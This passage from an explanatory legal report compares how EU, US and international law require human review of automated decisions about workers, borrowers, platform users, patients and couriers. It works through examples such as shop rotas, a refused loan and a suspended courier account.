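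The explanations also have to contain something the reviewer can check. "Low attendance score" only repeats the software's conclusion, whereas "absent on 4, 11 and 12 May" lets her look up the dates and discover that one was approved leave. The EDPS warns that explanations can make people rely on a system more, and researchers have tested this effect in experiments.

**Overrides count against the manager's labour budget.** Suppose her budget is 1,500 hours, exactly what the software's rota uses. She can still swap two workers on the same wage without exceeding it. But if she restores a worker's lost five-hour shift without taking five hours from someone else, she goes five hours over budget, and this is recorded in her appraisal. Her formal authority hasn't changed, so California's definition might still be met, but the EDPS's condition that reviewers need not fear consequences would not.

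Every shop manager works within a budget, though, and if any budget counted as improper pressure, hardly anyone could review a rota. It matters more whether head office excuses an overspend caused by the software's rota but penalises one caused by the manager's corrections, because that discourages her from disagreeing with the software. A reserve of 30 hours for corrections, 2% of the budget, would pay for six restored shifts a week and remove much of the pressure.

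### Records and override rates

The ICO tells organisations to keep a record of how a person was involved in each decision. The Uber deactivation case shows why this is in the employer's own interest. A useful record for the supermarket would include:

- who reviewed the assignment, when, and what information was on the screen;
- the scores and other inputs as they stood at that moment, since the software may update them later;
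- each change and the reason for it;
- a short reason for leaving a flagged or contested assignment unchanged;
- any override that a more senior manager later reversed.

Some logs can rule out a real review more easily than they can prove one. If a log shows that a manager approved 300 assignments with one click after 11 seconds, that all but rules out a real review. But she may have been serving customers while the page was open, so a log showing it open for 20 minutes doesn't prove that she reviewed anything. A note such as "checked May absences with payroll, one was approved leave" is much harder to produce without doing the work. The employer is also using these logs to monitor the manager, who is an employee too, so it should not collect more than it needs to show what she reviewed.

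The override rate, the share of the software's decisions that the manager changes, proves little by itself because it mixes three unknown quantities:

$$r = e\,d + (1-e)\,f$$

Here $r$ is the override rate, $e$ is the share of assignments that are wrong, $d$ is the share of wrong assignments that she changes, and $f$ is the share of sound assignments that she changes. Three hypothetical shops, each with 300 assignments, can have the same override rate for different reasons.

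| | Wrong assignments | Wrong ones changed | Sound ones changed | Override rate | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Good software, careful manager** | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1% | 0 |
| **Poor software, inattentive manager** | 30 | 3 | 0 | 1% | 27 |
| **Good software, manager who favours friends** | 3 | 0 | 3 | 1% | 3 |

An external audit of VioGén, Spain's system for assessing the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. The EDPS says this may reflect trust in the tool but also raises doubts about how independent the officers' judgment was. Data Protection Report recounts that in 2019 the ICO saw the problem as reviewers routinely agreeing with the output without being able to show that they had genuinely assessed it.

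To tell the three shops apart, an employer needs evidence beyond the ordinary approvals. It can estimate $e$ by having a second person work through a sample of assignments without seeing the software's proposal. It can estimate $d$ by planting errors. Airport security systems insert fictional threats into X-ray images to keep screeners alert and give them feedback, and the EDPS suggests that similar methods could help other overseers. In the supermarket, the software could add 20 faulty assignments to a draft rota, then remove any the manager misses before the shop publishes the rota. If she catches two, $d$ is around 10%.

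That estimate would probably be too generous for subtler mistakes. An attendance score that wrongly counts an approved absence is harder to spot than a shift given to someone on holiday. Some assignments also have no single right answer, as when two equally qualified workers both want Friday. The EDPS recommends giving reviewers criteria for such judgments. Without these criteria, neither the employer nor an auditor can tell which assignments were wrong.

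## Human review of decisions about consumers

Consumer laws require human involvement at different points in a decision. Under EU credit rules, a loan applicant can ask the lender to review an assessment that software helped to make. Online platforms in the EU may let software remove a post, but must involve qualified staff if the user complains. In California, software may approve a medical treatment, but only a clinician may refuse it as unnecessary. Some AI suppliers' terms also require businesses to provide human review.

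### Credit refusals in the EU

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2023/2225* (2023), the new Consumer Credit Directive, gives applicants a right to human intervention when a creditworthiness assessment "involves the use of automated processing of personal data". This right lets an applicant obtain a clear explanation of the assessment, express her point of view, and request a review of both the assessment and the lending decision. The lender must tell her that she has this right.

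"Involves" covers far more cases than "solely", the word used in Article 22 of the GDPR. If a bank employee considers a software-generated score and then decides to refuse a loan, the applicant can still ask for a review, without having to show that the refusal affected them significantly.

The directive also abolished its predecessor's €200 minimum and raised the ceiling to €100,000, according to Legal 500's *Consumer Credit Directive II (CCD2)* (2026). An €80 buy-now-pay-later purchase can therefore carry a right to human review, and the review may cost the lender more than it would earn on the purchase. Some interest-free credit offered directly by the seller remains exempt. In Austria, for example, the exemption generally requires the customer to pay in full within 50 days of delivery, according to Fellner Wratzfeld & Partners' *The Consumer Credit Amendment Act* (2026).

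Member states had to apply these rules from 20 November 2026, but many were late in writing them into national law. On 1 October the European Commission gave 16 countries, including France, Spain, Poland and the Netherlands, two months to finish, according to Infobae's *Bruselas da un ultimátum a España para adaptar las normas europeas* (2026). Ireland, also on the list, has since adopted regulations that apply from 20 November.

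The delay matters because a directive does not by itself bind a private lender. ECO's *Nova Diretiva do Crédito ao Consumo*, an opinion column, notes that borrowers in Portugal cannot invoke the directive directly against a bank, although courts should interpret existing national law in line with it. Without a national law implementing the directive, an applicant refused entirely by software can still use Article 22. But an applicant refused by an employee who followed the software's advice may have no right to a review, unless a court treats the score itself as the decision, as in SCHUFA.

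### What the lender has to explain

An applicant can hardly contest an assessment if she doesn't know what went into it. The Court of Justice dealt with this problem in February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had automatically assessed her as insufficiently creditworthy. Yet her credit score was good, according to the blog post *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025).

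An Austrian court had already ruled that the agency broke the GDPR by not giving her meaningful information about the logic involved. A second court had to enforce that ruling but didn't know what the agency should hand over. According to Stibbe's *CJEU confirms “right of explanation”*, the second court's expert wanted the mathematical formula, the values assigned to the customer and the intervals within which different data received the same value.

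The Court of Justice chose a test based on what the customer could understand and use. According to the CJEU's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the agency must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can tell which of her data it used and how. It may be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. Handing over an algorithm is not enough, and A&O Shearman's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access* notes that a detailed description of every computing step is not enough either.

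Because of the word "actually", the agency's explanation has to cover any difference between the result it reported to the customer and the one it used in the real assessment. A general leaflet about credit scoring would not let her discover such a difference.

An agency that considers part of the explanation a trade secret must give that part to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the customer may see. National law cannot automatically exclude such information from disclosure. This stops companies from deciding for themselves what to keep secret, but it can lead to long proceedings over a small contract.

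The judgment interprets the GDPR's rules on solely automated decisions. Courts may well apply the same standard to the credit directive, which also requires a clear explanation when decisions are only partly automated.

### One refused loan, step by step

Suppose a woman applies for a €6,000 loan over three years, with a monthly instalment of €185. The lender's software records a net income of €1,900 a month and outgoings of €1,750, including €240 for a car loan that it found in a credit register. After the new instalment, she would be €35 short each month. Under the lender's policy, borrowers should have at least €200 left, so the software refuses her.

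The lender must tell the consumer about the refusal without delay and, where relevant, refer her to debt advice. It must also tell her that the assessment used automated processing, that she has a right to a human assessment, and how she can contest the decision. If the refusal is based on the register, the lender must also give her, free of charge, the result of the search, the details of the register and the categories of data considered.

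She asks for an explanation. A useful one would list the income and outgoings and show that she would have passed if her outgoings had been €235 lower. She would then notice that the outgoings include a car loan she paid off last month.

She asks the lender to review the assessment and the decision, and includes the letter confirming her final payment. She should also complain to the register, because otherwise the next lender may find the same outdated entry. The directive requires member states to have procedures for such complaints.

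In the reassessment, the reviewer can verify the letter, remove the €240 and recalculate. He can also consider relevant circumstances that the software missed. He may not use health data or information from social networks, or rely only on her credit history.

What he can do next depends on what he finds.

| Finding | Left after the instalment | Possible outcome |
|---|---|---|
| The car loan is paid off. | €205 | The lender may approve the loan but does not have to. |
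| The car loan is paid off, but her rent has risen by €60. | €145 | She misses the lender's own margin. The reviewer may approve an exception if he has that authority and the evidence shows she is likely to repay. |
| The letter concerns a different loan, and the car loan is still running. | −€35 | The lender must refuse unless other evidence shows that she is likely to repay. |

The first row contains the main limit on the consumer's right. A recital in the text published by the Council of the EU preserves the lender's freedom of contract even after a positive assessment, and another says that a review need not lead to credit. The third row reflects a duty to protect borrowers from debts they can't afford, so the reviewer must not approve a loan out of sympathy. After both parties sign, the lender cannot cancel the loan over a mistake it later finds in the assessment, unless the borrower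 knowingly withheld or falsified information.

The directive's provision on human intervention does not set a deadline for the review, define the reviewer's authority, or require the reviewer to be someone other than the employee who made the first decision. National regulators will probably have to fill these gaps.

If the refusal stands, she can use an out-of-court complaints body, complain to the data protection authority about inaccurate data or a poor explanation, or sue, for example over discrimination. None of these will normally force the lender to grant the loan, so many applicants will try another lender.

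The penalties for careless assessments do little for someone who was wrongly refused a loan. Dawn.fi's *Osta nyt, maksa myöhemmin -maksutavoille uudet säännöt* (2026) reports that in Finland, a borrower whose lender failed to assess her properly repays only the principal, without interest or other credit costs, unless the breach was minor. An applicant who was refused has no interest to cancel, so the penalty gives lenders a stronger reason to avoid bad approvals than bad refusals.

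### Reasons without a review in the United States

Federal credit law in the United States entitles the same applicant to reasons for a refusal but does not give her a right to have a person reconsider it. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a lender generally has 30 days after receiving a completed application to notify her of its decision. If it refuses, it must give her the specific principal reasons or tell her that she can request them. Saying that she failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough.

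If the lender relied on a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires it to name the agency that supplied the report. The applicant can then get a free copy and dispute errors, which the agency generally has 30 days to investigate. Some lenders reconsider applications, but neither statute requires them to.

In the car loan example, the American route could work nearly as well as the European one. The applicant learns that her existing obligations are too high for her income, finds the old loan in her credit report, has the agency correct it and applies again. This works less well when the lender's own software misread her bank statements, because the credit agency has nothing to correct. It also does little for someone whose data are accurate but whose circumstances the software handles badly, such as a nurse about to start a better-paid job. Human review is most useful in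 those two cases. For simple data errors, a clear explanation of the refusal and a right to correction may achieve most of the benefit at lower cost.

### Complaints to online platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act lets platforms automate their first decision about a user's post or account but requires human involvement if the user complains. When a platform removes a post, reduces its visibility or suspends an account, it must usually give reasons and disclose any use of automated means. The user then has at least six months to complain free of charge. Under Article 20, the platform must decide complaints under the supervision of appropriately qualified staff and "not solely on the basis of automated means".

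This arrangement suits services that make very many decisions, most of which nobody contests. It also avoids disputes about whether a decision is significant enough to qualify for review, since users can complain even if the platform has only hidden a comment of theirs. Small and micro enterprises are generally exempt.

The wording is weaker than requiring a person to decide each complaint. A platform might have software propose outcomes while one employee supervises thousands of them. To satisfy "not solely", that employee should have some real influence on each result, but the Act doesn't specify how much time or information she needs. If a complaint contains sufficient grounds, the platform must reverse its decision without undue delay. Otherwise the user can go to a certified dispute settlement body, whose decision does not bind the platform, or to court.

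### Health insurance

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, requires human judgment before a refusal of care takes effect. It applies to health plans and insurers that use software in utilization review, which determines whether a treatment is medically necessary and therefore covered. The software may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues may do so, after considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances.

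The law lets insurers automate approvals. Treating approvals differently from denials makes sense for patients, who have little reason to contest an approval but may suffer while they wait to appeal a denial. It also saves clinicians' time for the decisions most likely to do harm.

Other states use different wording. Texas prohibits utilization reviewers from using an automated system to make an adverse determination "wholly or partly", while Nebraska prohibits denials based solely on an AI algorithm. An insurer whose doctor relies heavily on a software recommendation would have a stronger defense in Nebraska than in Texas.

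A doctor's review can be a formality. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had rejected over 300,000 payment requests in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the account. A law that only required a doctor's signature would have permitted the reported practice, so SB 1120's list of what the clinician must consider matters as much as its requirement that the clinician be licensed.

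SB 1120 does not apply to everyone with health coverage in California. Federal law governs plans that employers fund themselves, and state insurance rules generally don't apply to them.

### Reaching a person in customer service

Some rules give consumers a right to speak to a person but not to have a decision reviewed. Spain's customer service law of December 2025 gives customers of large companies and providers of basic services, such as energy suppliers, a right to speak to a person instead of only a recorded menu or chatbot. The law is in force, but existing services have until late December 2026 to adapt.

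A right to reach a person helps customers whose problem doesn't fit the menu or who can't use the chatbot. It does not guarantee that the person who answers can review or change the software's decision, and some agents can only read the refusal aloud.

### Whether workers need different rules

Workers seem to need more protection than consumers because they deal with the scheduling software every week and depend on the employer that uses it. Leaving a job over a bad rota is far harder than applying to a second bank, and consumers, who can often choose another supplier, deal with a particular system only occasionally.

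Consumers often have less choice than this comparison suggests. A second bank may consult the same credit register as the first, and a patient usually cannot change insurer halfway through treatment. A trader whose customers all use one platform may depend on it as much as an employee depends on an employer. The strictest of these consumer rules cover health insurance, where people can seldom shop around. If dependence justifies strong protection for them, it should also justify it for workers.

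EU law makes it easier for some consumers than for workers to get a human review. Where the credit directive applies, a shopper refused €80 of credit can request a review because software was involved in the assessment. An employee who relies on Article 22 alone must show that the decision was solely automated and affected her significantly, even if she has lost a quarter of her hours. The stricter test for workers seems hard to justify, since an employer already has a contract with the worker, while a lender has no prior obligation to an applicant.

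Employers can reasonably object that scheduling would produce too many decisions to review. A lender assesses an application once, but a supermarket with 60 workers publishes a new rota every week. If 5% of the workers asked for a review and each review took 15 minutes, the supermarket would spend 45 minutes a week on them. Most supermarkets could manage that, though if the same dispute recurred every Friday, they would need to correct the software or its settings instead of reviewing the complaint each week.

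Some differences between consumers and workers justify different procedures. A borrower can still get her loan after a late review, but a worker cannot get back a shift that has passed. Workers therefore need review deadlines tied to the start of the shift, which the credit directive does not provide. Approving one loan also does not usually take money from another applicant, but giving a worker more hours may mean taking them from a colleague. Unless the employer has set hours aside for corrections, the reviewer needs a fair rule for choosing who loses them.

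Workers are also better placed than consumers to act together. They can compare rotas and bargain through a union over how the software ranks them, while people turned down by the same bank will probably never meet. This supports giving workers collective rights in addition to individual review, but not as a replacement for it, because a union may have little reason to challenge an error in one member's attendance record.

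Complaining is also riskier for a worker than for a refused borrower, who has little to lose by asking the bank to look again. A worker may fear that the manager who handles her complaint will give her worse shifts. Workers with a right to review therefore also need protection against retaliation, and preferably a reviewer who does not set their shifts.

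## Platform work and the EU plan for other workplaces

People who find work through an app such as Uber's or Deliveroo's have stronger rights against automated decisions than other workers in the EU, at least on paper. The Platform Work Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024) of the European Parliament and Council, covers even decisions that software only supports, so a courier doesn't have to prove that no person looked at the decision about her. It also prohibits retaliation against people who complain. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law, and most missed the deadline. The European Parliament has asked for similar rights for all workers, and the Commission is preparing a law that may include some of them.

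### Who can use the directive

A company is a "digital labour platform" if it provides a service at least partly at a distance by electronic means, does so at a customer's request, organises individuals' paid work as an essential part of the service, and uses automated systems to monitor workers or to take or support decisions about them. Delivery and ride-hailing apps meet these conditions, and apps for cleaning, care work or translation can too.

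The EU's platform work directive does not cover a shop that serves customers at the counter, however automated its rota is. It is less clear whether the directive covers firms that sell services online. The Legal 500's *Implementation Of The EU Platform Workers Directive* (2026) calls it a misconception that the directive covers only gig-economy companies. A supermarket that delivers online orders might have to ask whether organising its drivers' work is an essential part of the delivery service or only incidental to selling groceries.

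Most of the chapter on algorithmic management protects everyone who works through a platform, including people who are genuinely self-employed. The rules on health and safety and on consulting workers' representatives protect only those with an employment relationship. The directive makes that relationship easier to establish. If the facts show that the platform directs and controls the work, the law presumes employment unless the platform proves otherwise. Human Rights Watch's *EU: Act Now on Gig Worker Protections* (2026) cites a Commission estimate that roughly a fifth of the EU's platform workers are labelled self-employed when they should count as employees.

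### The duties, article by article

**Articles 7 and 8** limit how a platform's software may use workers' data. A platform may not use it to process data about a worker's emotional state or private conversations, collect data while she is neither working nor offering to work, or predict whether she will join a union. The platform must also assess the data protection risks of its systems, ask workers for their views, and give the assessment to their representatives.

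**Article 9** requires the platform to tell workers in writing which decisions the software takes or supports, the main parameters it uses and their relative importance, and the grounds on which the platform suspends accounts or refuses payment. Workers must get this information by their first day, before any change that affects working conditions, and whenever they ask. Their representatives get a more detailed version before the platform starts using the system. SCHUFA, by contrast, could treat its factors and weights as trade secrets until someone went to court.

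**Article 10** covers oversight of the system as a whole. At least every two years, the platform must evaluate, with workers' representatives involved, how individual decisions have affected workers and whether it has treated them equally. It needs enough staff for this, with the competence, training and authority to override automated decisions. The platform may not dismiss, discipline or otherwise penalise these staff for doing this work. The EDPS recommends that reviewers should not have to fear the consequences of an override, and for platforms this is now a legal duty. If the evaluation finds a high risk of discrimination or decisions that infringed workers' rights, the platform must prevent this from happening again, if necessary by changing the system or switching it off.

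Under Article 10(5), only "a human being" may restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's contract or account, or make any other equally detrimental decision.

**Article 11** entitles workers to an oral or written explanation of any decision that the software made or supported, and to a contact person to discuss it with. For more serious decisions, including suspensions, refusals to pay and anything else that affects essential aspects of the contract, the platform must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. Workers can ask for a review, and the platform must send a precise written reply within two weeks. If the decision infringed their rights, the platform must correct it or, if that isn't possible, pay adequate compensation. Self-employed people who count as "business users" under the EU's 2019 regulation on online intermediation services cannot use Article 11.

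Although its title is "Human review", the article does not require the reviewer to be someone other than the person who took the decision.

**Articles 12 to 14** come closest in the chapter to protecting workers as a group. A platform may not use its systems in a way that puts undue pressure on employed workers or endangers their health. It must inform and consult their representatives about decisions likely to introduce or substantially change such a system. The representatives may bring in an expert, and the platform pays if it has more than 250 workers in the country. Where there are no representatives, the platform must inform the workers directly but does not have to consult them.

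Breaches of Articles 7 to 11 can lead to fines of up to the GDPR's higher limit, which is €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is greater. A court can also order the platform to disclose evidence, including confidential information.

### A suspended account

Suppose a self-employed courier works six days a week and earns about €80 a day in a country that has put the directive into national law. On the morning of Monday 1 March, the platform's software detects that she marked three orders as collected while her phone was far from the restaurant. It blocks her account and sends her a message about "suspicious activity".

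The block is unlawful even if she did cheat, because no human decided on it. The software may flag her and pass the evidence to an employee, but Article 10(5) makes no exception for a short block while someone checks. Platforms can reasonably object that this lets fraud continue overnight, but they will have to keep someone on duty or accept some losses until morning.

An employee might instead confirm suspensions from a list at a rate of 200 an hour, or one every 18 seconds. The directive doesn't define how much thought a human decision requires. Its rules on competence and training apply to staff who oversee and evaluate the system, and don't expressly cover those who suspend people. The courier could still argue that the employee's role was little more than symbolic, as the drivers did successfully against Uber in Amsterdam.

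She should have received written reasons by the time the block took effect. "Suspicious activity" is too vague for her to contest. If the platform lists the three orders, with times and distances, she can point out that the restaurant is in a shopping centre where phones regularly report the wrong position.

She requests a review on 8 March, so the platform has until 22 March to reply. But Article 11(3) requires it to correct an unlawful decision within two weeks of taking it, which means by 15 March. If the platform waits until the last day to reply, it may therefore be a week late with the correction. National laws will need to reconcile the two deadlines.

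If the platform restores her account on the morning of 15 March, she will have lost 12 working days and about €960. Restoring the account does not replace that income, so she has a good claim to compensation. The platform must also prevent similar mistakes, for instance by no longer treating location data from that shopping centre as proof of fraud.

The burden of proof may depend on the country. While Estonia was preparing its law, its economy minister, Erkki Keldo, said platforms would bear the burden when they block an account, according to ERR News' *How will the incoming platform work law affect workers' security?*. The directive itself shifts the burden to platforms in disputes over employment status, and when a dismissed worker presents facts that suggest the platform was punishing her for using her rights. It doesn't do so for an ordinary suspension.

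### Fewer offers and no notice

Suppose instead that the courier's account stays open, but her offers fall from 60 a week to 40 over a month, and nobody tells her about any decision.

One possible cause is that the platform has started to rank couriers lower if they decline long trips, which she often does. Another is that it has signed up more couriers. If 200 people shared 12,000 orders a week and 300 share them now, the average per courier has fallen from 60 to 40 without any change in her ranking. She loses a third of her offers in both cases, but the directive helps her much more if the ranking is the cause.

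| | Account suspended | Offers fall because of a new ranking rule | Offers fall because of 100 new couriers |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Information beforehand** | The possible grounds for suspension | The new rule, before it applies | None required about recruitment |
| **A person must decide** | Yes | Only if the loss is as serious as a restriction or suspension | Probably not |
| **Explanation** | Written reasons by the day it takes effect | On request, with written reasons if it affects essential aspects of the contract | On request, for how the software allocates offers to her |
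| **Review** | Written reply within two weeks | Written reply within two weeks | The same, but there is probably nothing to correct |

The hardest entry in the table is whether the new ranking rule causes a loss equivalent to a suspension. A courier who gets no offers is in the same position as one whose account is blocked, so a person should have to make that decision. It is less clear whether a loss of one third counts. If courts set the threshold very low, a person might have to approve the thousands of ordinary dispatch decisions a large platform makes, but a very high threshold could let a platform halve someone's income without any human decision.

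She can request an explanation and a review even if that argument fails, because the directive's definition of an automated decision-making system includes systems that decide on "access to" work assignments. The review might show that the software counted orders she never received as declined. The two-yearly evaluation could reveal a wider problem, such as a rule that penalises people for being ill. An Italian court found a similar problem with a ranking that gave some riders earlier access to shifts.

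Recruitment is a staffing decision, but no article lets her contest it. However, Article 17 requires platforms to tell her representatives how many people work through the platform and, on request, their average weekly hours and income, with updates generally every six months. A union could use these figures in bargaining if, for example, they showed that the workforce had grown by half while average income had fallen by a third. But the platform's duty to consult covers changes to its automated systems, not how many couriers it signs up.

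### Four countries on time

Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the deadline, according to 444's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre* (2026), a Hungarian news report that relays a count by EUobserver. Malta and Cyprus already had laws that give platform workers employment status, and Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had met parts of the directive. Eight countries, including Germany, had not published a draft by late November, Human Rights Watch reported.

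As with the credit directive, workers can't enforce the new rights against a private company until national law includes them. If software blocks a Berlin courier's account, she can't rely on Article 10(5) against the platform. She can use Article 22 of the GDPR, but the platform may reply that it needed to automate the decision to perform its contract with her, or that an employee took part in it.

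The Commission can take late governments to the Court of Justice, which fined Germany €34 million in 2025 for its delay with the EU's whistleblower directive. Human Rights Watch suspects that some governments are waiting in the hope that the EU will weaken the platform rules, since employers' groups have asked the Commission to rewrite parts of them. Silvia Rainone, a researcher at the European Trade Union Institute, is not surprised by some of the delays in countries with elections. She is more worried about Czechia, where she sees a serious risk that the government will use the new law to reduce protection in other sectors, according to Europinione's *Quattro paesi ue hanno implementato legge per proteggere lavoratori piattaforma* (2026). The directive bans using it to lower existing standards, but the ban mentions only platform workers, so it may not protect workers in other sectors.

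The rules will differ even among governments that act. Estonia planned to do the minimum. Poland's draft would let the labour inspectorate reclassify self-employed workers as employees and would extend the presumption of employment to intermediaries.

### The ILO's weaker version

The International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency in which governments, employers and unions jointly set labour standards, adopted Convention No. 193, the *Convention concerning decent work in the platform economy*, on 12 June 2026. The vote was 406 to 8, with the United States voting against, according to Littler's *ILO Adopts Convention Governing Platform Workers*.

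Before workers start, platforms must tell them whether automated systems monitor them or generate decisions about their work, and how much this affects their working conditions or access to work. Under Article 15, workers can request a written explanation of significant decisions that harm their working arrangements and access to work. They can also request a review of decisions that withhold money due to them, suspend or deactivate their account, or end their engagement. The platform must have "appropriate human involvement" when it provides the explanation or review.

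The courier whose offers fell by a third could therefore get an explanation under the Convention, but not a review unless the fall amounted to one of the listed outcomes. If software suspended her, she would have a right to a review afterwards, but the Convention doesn't require a person to make the original decision. Its only time limit is "without unreasonable delay". The Convention applies to decisions "generated by" an automated system, so a platform could argue that it doesn't cover a decision an employee confirmed. EU law avoids this argument by also covering decisions that software supports.

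The wording is weaker partly because the text is meant for countries with very different labour laws. Even a right to an explanation would be new for a courier in a country with no rules on automated suspensions.

The Convention does not bind any country yet. It takes effect twelve months after two countries have registered their ratifications, so it cannot apply before June 2027, and then only in countries that have ratified it. In late November 2026, Human Rights Watch was still urging EU governments to ratify it.

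### Parliament's plan for all workers

In its resolution of 17 December 2025, the European Parliament asked the Commission to propose a law on algorithmic management covering all workers and employers in the EU. The resolution itself gives nobody any rights. It makes the proposal conditional on an impact assessment, including a test of the effects on small businesses.

Parliament borrowed the platform directive's definition, so its plan covers software that supports decisions as well as software that makes them. Workers could ask for an explanation of decisions that affect essential aspects of their employment, and the resolution expressly includes working time scheduling. A worker who believes such a decision infringed her rights could ask for a review. If it did, the employer would have to take the necessary steps, including adequate compensation.

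The shop worker who lost her Friday shift could use this even if her manager had read and approved the rota, because she would no longer have to argue that the decision was solely automated. But she would still have to say which right the decision infringed, and being ranked eighth of twelve is not in itself an infringement.

Parliament's list of decisions that only a person may take is longer in some respects than the platform directive's. It covers hiring, dismissal, contract renewal, disciplinary action and "any changes in remuneration". Shift assignment isn't on the list, but an hourly worker who loses five hours of work also loses the pay for them. If that counts as a change in remuneration, a person would have to decide on much of the rota. Parliament probably meant changes in the rate of pay, but a law would have to make this clear.

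Beyond individual review, the plan would let workers or their representatives ask the employer to review how the whole system functions if they had a justified concern about systematic bias, faults or a threat to health. Employers would also have to consult workers' representatives about the effects on workload, work intensity and scheduling before introducing or updating a system that directly affects, for example, task allocation or working time. If changing a target counts as updating the system, both the review and the consultation could cover the shop's rise from 60 to 70 transactions per cashier, without any cashier having to show that the target was a decision about her.

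In two respects, Parliament asked for less than platform workers have. It wants explanations "in reasonable time" and sets no two-week limit for reviews. Its section on oversight gives reviewers authority to override the software but leaves out the platform directive's specific protection against reprisals for doing so.

### The Quality Jobs Act

The Commission is supposed to respond in the Quality Jobs Act, which its president, Ursula von der Leyen, announced in September 2025. Algorithmic management is one of the act's five subjects, alongside health and safety, subcontracting, the green and digital transitions, and enforcement. The Commission consulted unions and employers a second time from 20 July to 28 September 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission opens second-phase consultation on Quality Jobs Act* (2026), and promised a proposal later that year. Roxana Mînzatu,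 the commissioner responsible, hoped the Commission would adopt it in early December.

The act had apparently not been published by 4 December 2026, so its likely content is known only in outline. The consultation notice mentions making automated decisions "more transparent and human-centred" and protecting employees from excessive monitoring. In *Towards a quality jobs act*, a briefing for members of the European Parliament, Pape cautions that the Commission may not propose new measures in all five areas.

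Publication would only start the legislative process. The Commission proposed the Platform Work Directive in December 2021, five years before the deadline for national laws. At the same pace, workers in shops and factories would get their new rights at the end of 2031.

### Whether existing law is enough

The European Trade Union Confederation wants a law based on the principle that a human remains in control. Its confederal secretary, Tea Jarc, says that the spread of AI is exposing more and more workers to intrusive algorithmic management. The legal argument for a new law is that each existing one leaves a gap. The platform directive covers only platforms, and the AI Act does not cover software that falls outside its definition of AI. Social Europe's *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table* argues that a system can also comply with the GDPR while imposing unreasonable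 targets or unfair schedules. For example, head office can raise the shop's target from 60 to 70 without using personal data, so data protection law does little to limit the increase.

Employers can answer that other laws already deal with the target, so a new act would mostly repeat existing duties. The EU's framework directive on health and safety obliges them to protect workers in every aspect related to work, which includes its pace. Another directive requires larger employers to inform and consult representatives about decisions likely to lead to substantial changes in work organisation. BusinessEurope, the main European employers' federation, considers job quality in Europe generally good and warns that excessive regulation could harm competitiveness, according to Pape. Parliament's own resolution gives this side some support by citing an OECD survey in which 60% of managers said that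 algorithmic management improved their decisions. The resolution also states that 64% of small and medium-sized firms see regulatory obstacles or administrative burdens as their biggest problem.

Employers differ in how strongly they oppose the Commission's plans. Otto reports in *Pracodawcy ostrzegają przed rewolucją w podwykonawstwie* that Robert Lisicki of Lewiatan, a Polish employers' confederation, called the Commission's early account of AI and algorithmic management balanced. Polish businesses were much more worried about the plans for subcontracting.

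The unions' best reply is that general duties have not kept workers informed. According to figures in the resolution, more than half of employers and managers say they told staff about the digital technologies they use, but fewer than half of workers say they were told, and only 18% report a detailed explanation. The question covered digital technology in general, so the figures may overstate the problem with scheduling software. Employers could also say that poor compliance calls for better enforcement rather than another law.

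That is a fair answer on information and consultation, where there are duties to enforce, but not on individual review. No EU law gives a shop worker a general right to have her shift reconsidered when a manager made the decision with the software's help, so labour inspectors have no such right to enforce.

The strength of the objection about cost depends on which version of the right the Commission chooses. If it copied Article 11 in full and courts treated every shift as an essential aspect of the contract, a supermarket with 300 shift assignments a week might have to write reasons for each one. Parliament's version requires an explanation only when a worker asks for one. Small firms could probably cope with that, particularly where the manager who approved the rota also answers the request.

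## Automated decisions about workers in California and other US states

From 1 July 2027, California employers will need a person to check some automated decisions about employees, but only those to discipline or dismiss them. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law, SB 947, on 30 September 2026, a year after he vetoed a broader bill. The state's privacy regulations cover more decisions, including who gets which work, but employers can still use software to assign shifts without offering human review.

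### Which systems and decisions SB 947 covers

The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), calls the software an "automated decision system". The term covers any computational process derived from machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI that produces a simplified output, such as a score or recommendation. The term applies only if the output assists or replaces human discretion and materially affects people.

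The software doesn't have to be AI, because "data analytics" is enough. A program that turns clock-in times into an attendance score is probably covered. National Law Review's *California's ‘No Robo Bosses Act’* lists attendance analytics and productivity scores among the likely examples. The clock-in records alone are not covered, because the law excludes databases and calculators.

The law applies to public and private employers of any size. It protects only employees, whereas the version legislators debated in June 2026 also protected independent contractors. Uber and Lyft were registered opponents of that version. The law still protects a driver who is legally an employee, regardless of how her contract classifies her.

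The decision must be a "disciplinary or termination decision", and the law doesn't define either term. Dismissals and formal warnings clearly qualify. The operative rules on human review don't mention hours, schedules or assignment of work.

### What a person has to check

An employer may not rely solely on an automated decision system to discipline or dismiss someone. If the employer relies "primarily" on the system, a person must corroborate the decision. If the employer relies on it less than that, the law requires no human check, because someone is presumably already deciding on other grounds.

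The law doesn't define "primarily" either. Suppose a manager dismisses a cashier after reading an attendance score of 58 and a supervisor's two-line note. The employer can say that the note mattered as much as the score. But in an enforcement case, once someone shows that the employer used a system to make a disciplinary decision, the employer must prove that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. As in the Uber deactivation case, missing records would hurt the employer.

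To corroborate the decision, the reviewer can use the data behind the output or other relevant information, such as personnel files, the employee's work, managers' evaluations and witness interviews. If the reviewer can't corroborate the output, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it for the decision. National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* gives the example of software that flags chronic absenteeism from timecards. If the reviewer finds in the personnel file that the employee was on protected leave, the employer cannot discipline the employee based on the flag.

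That check works because the reviewer opened a second source. The law would also let her corroborate the flag with the timecards alone, even if they wrongly list an approved absence as unexplained. The June version required an "independent investigation", according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 947 (McNerney)* (2026), but the legislature dropped that requirement before passing the bill.

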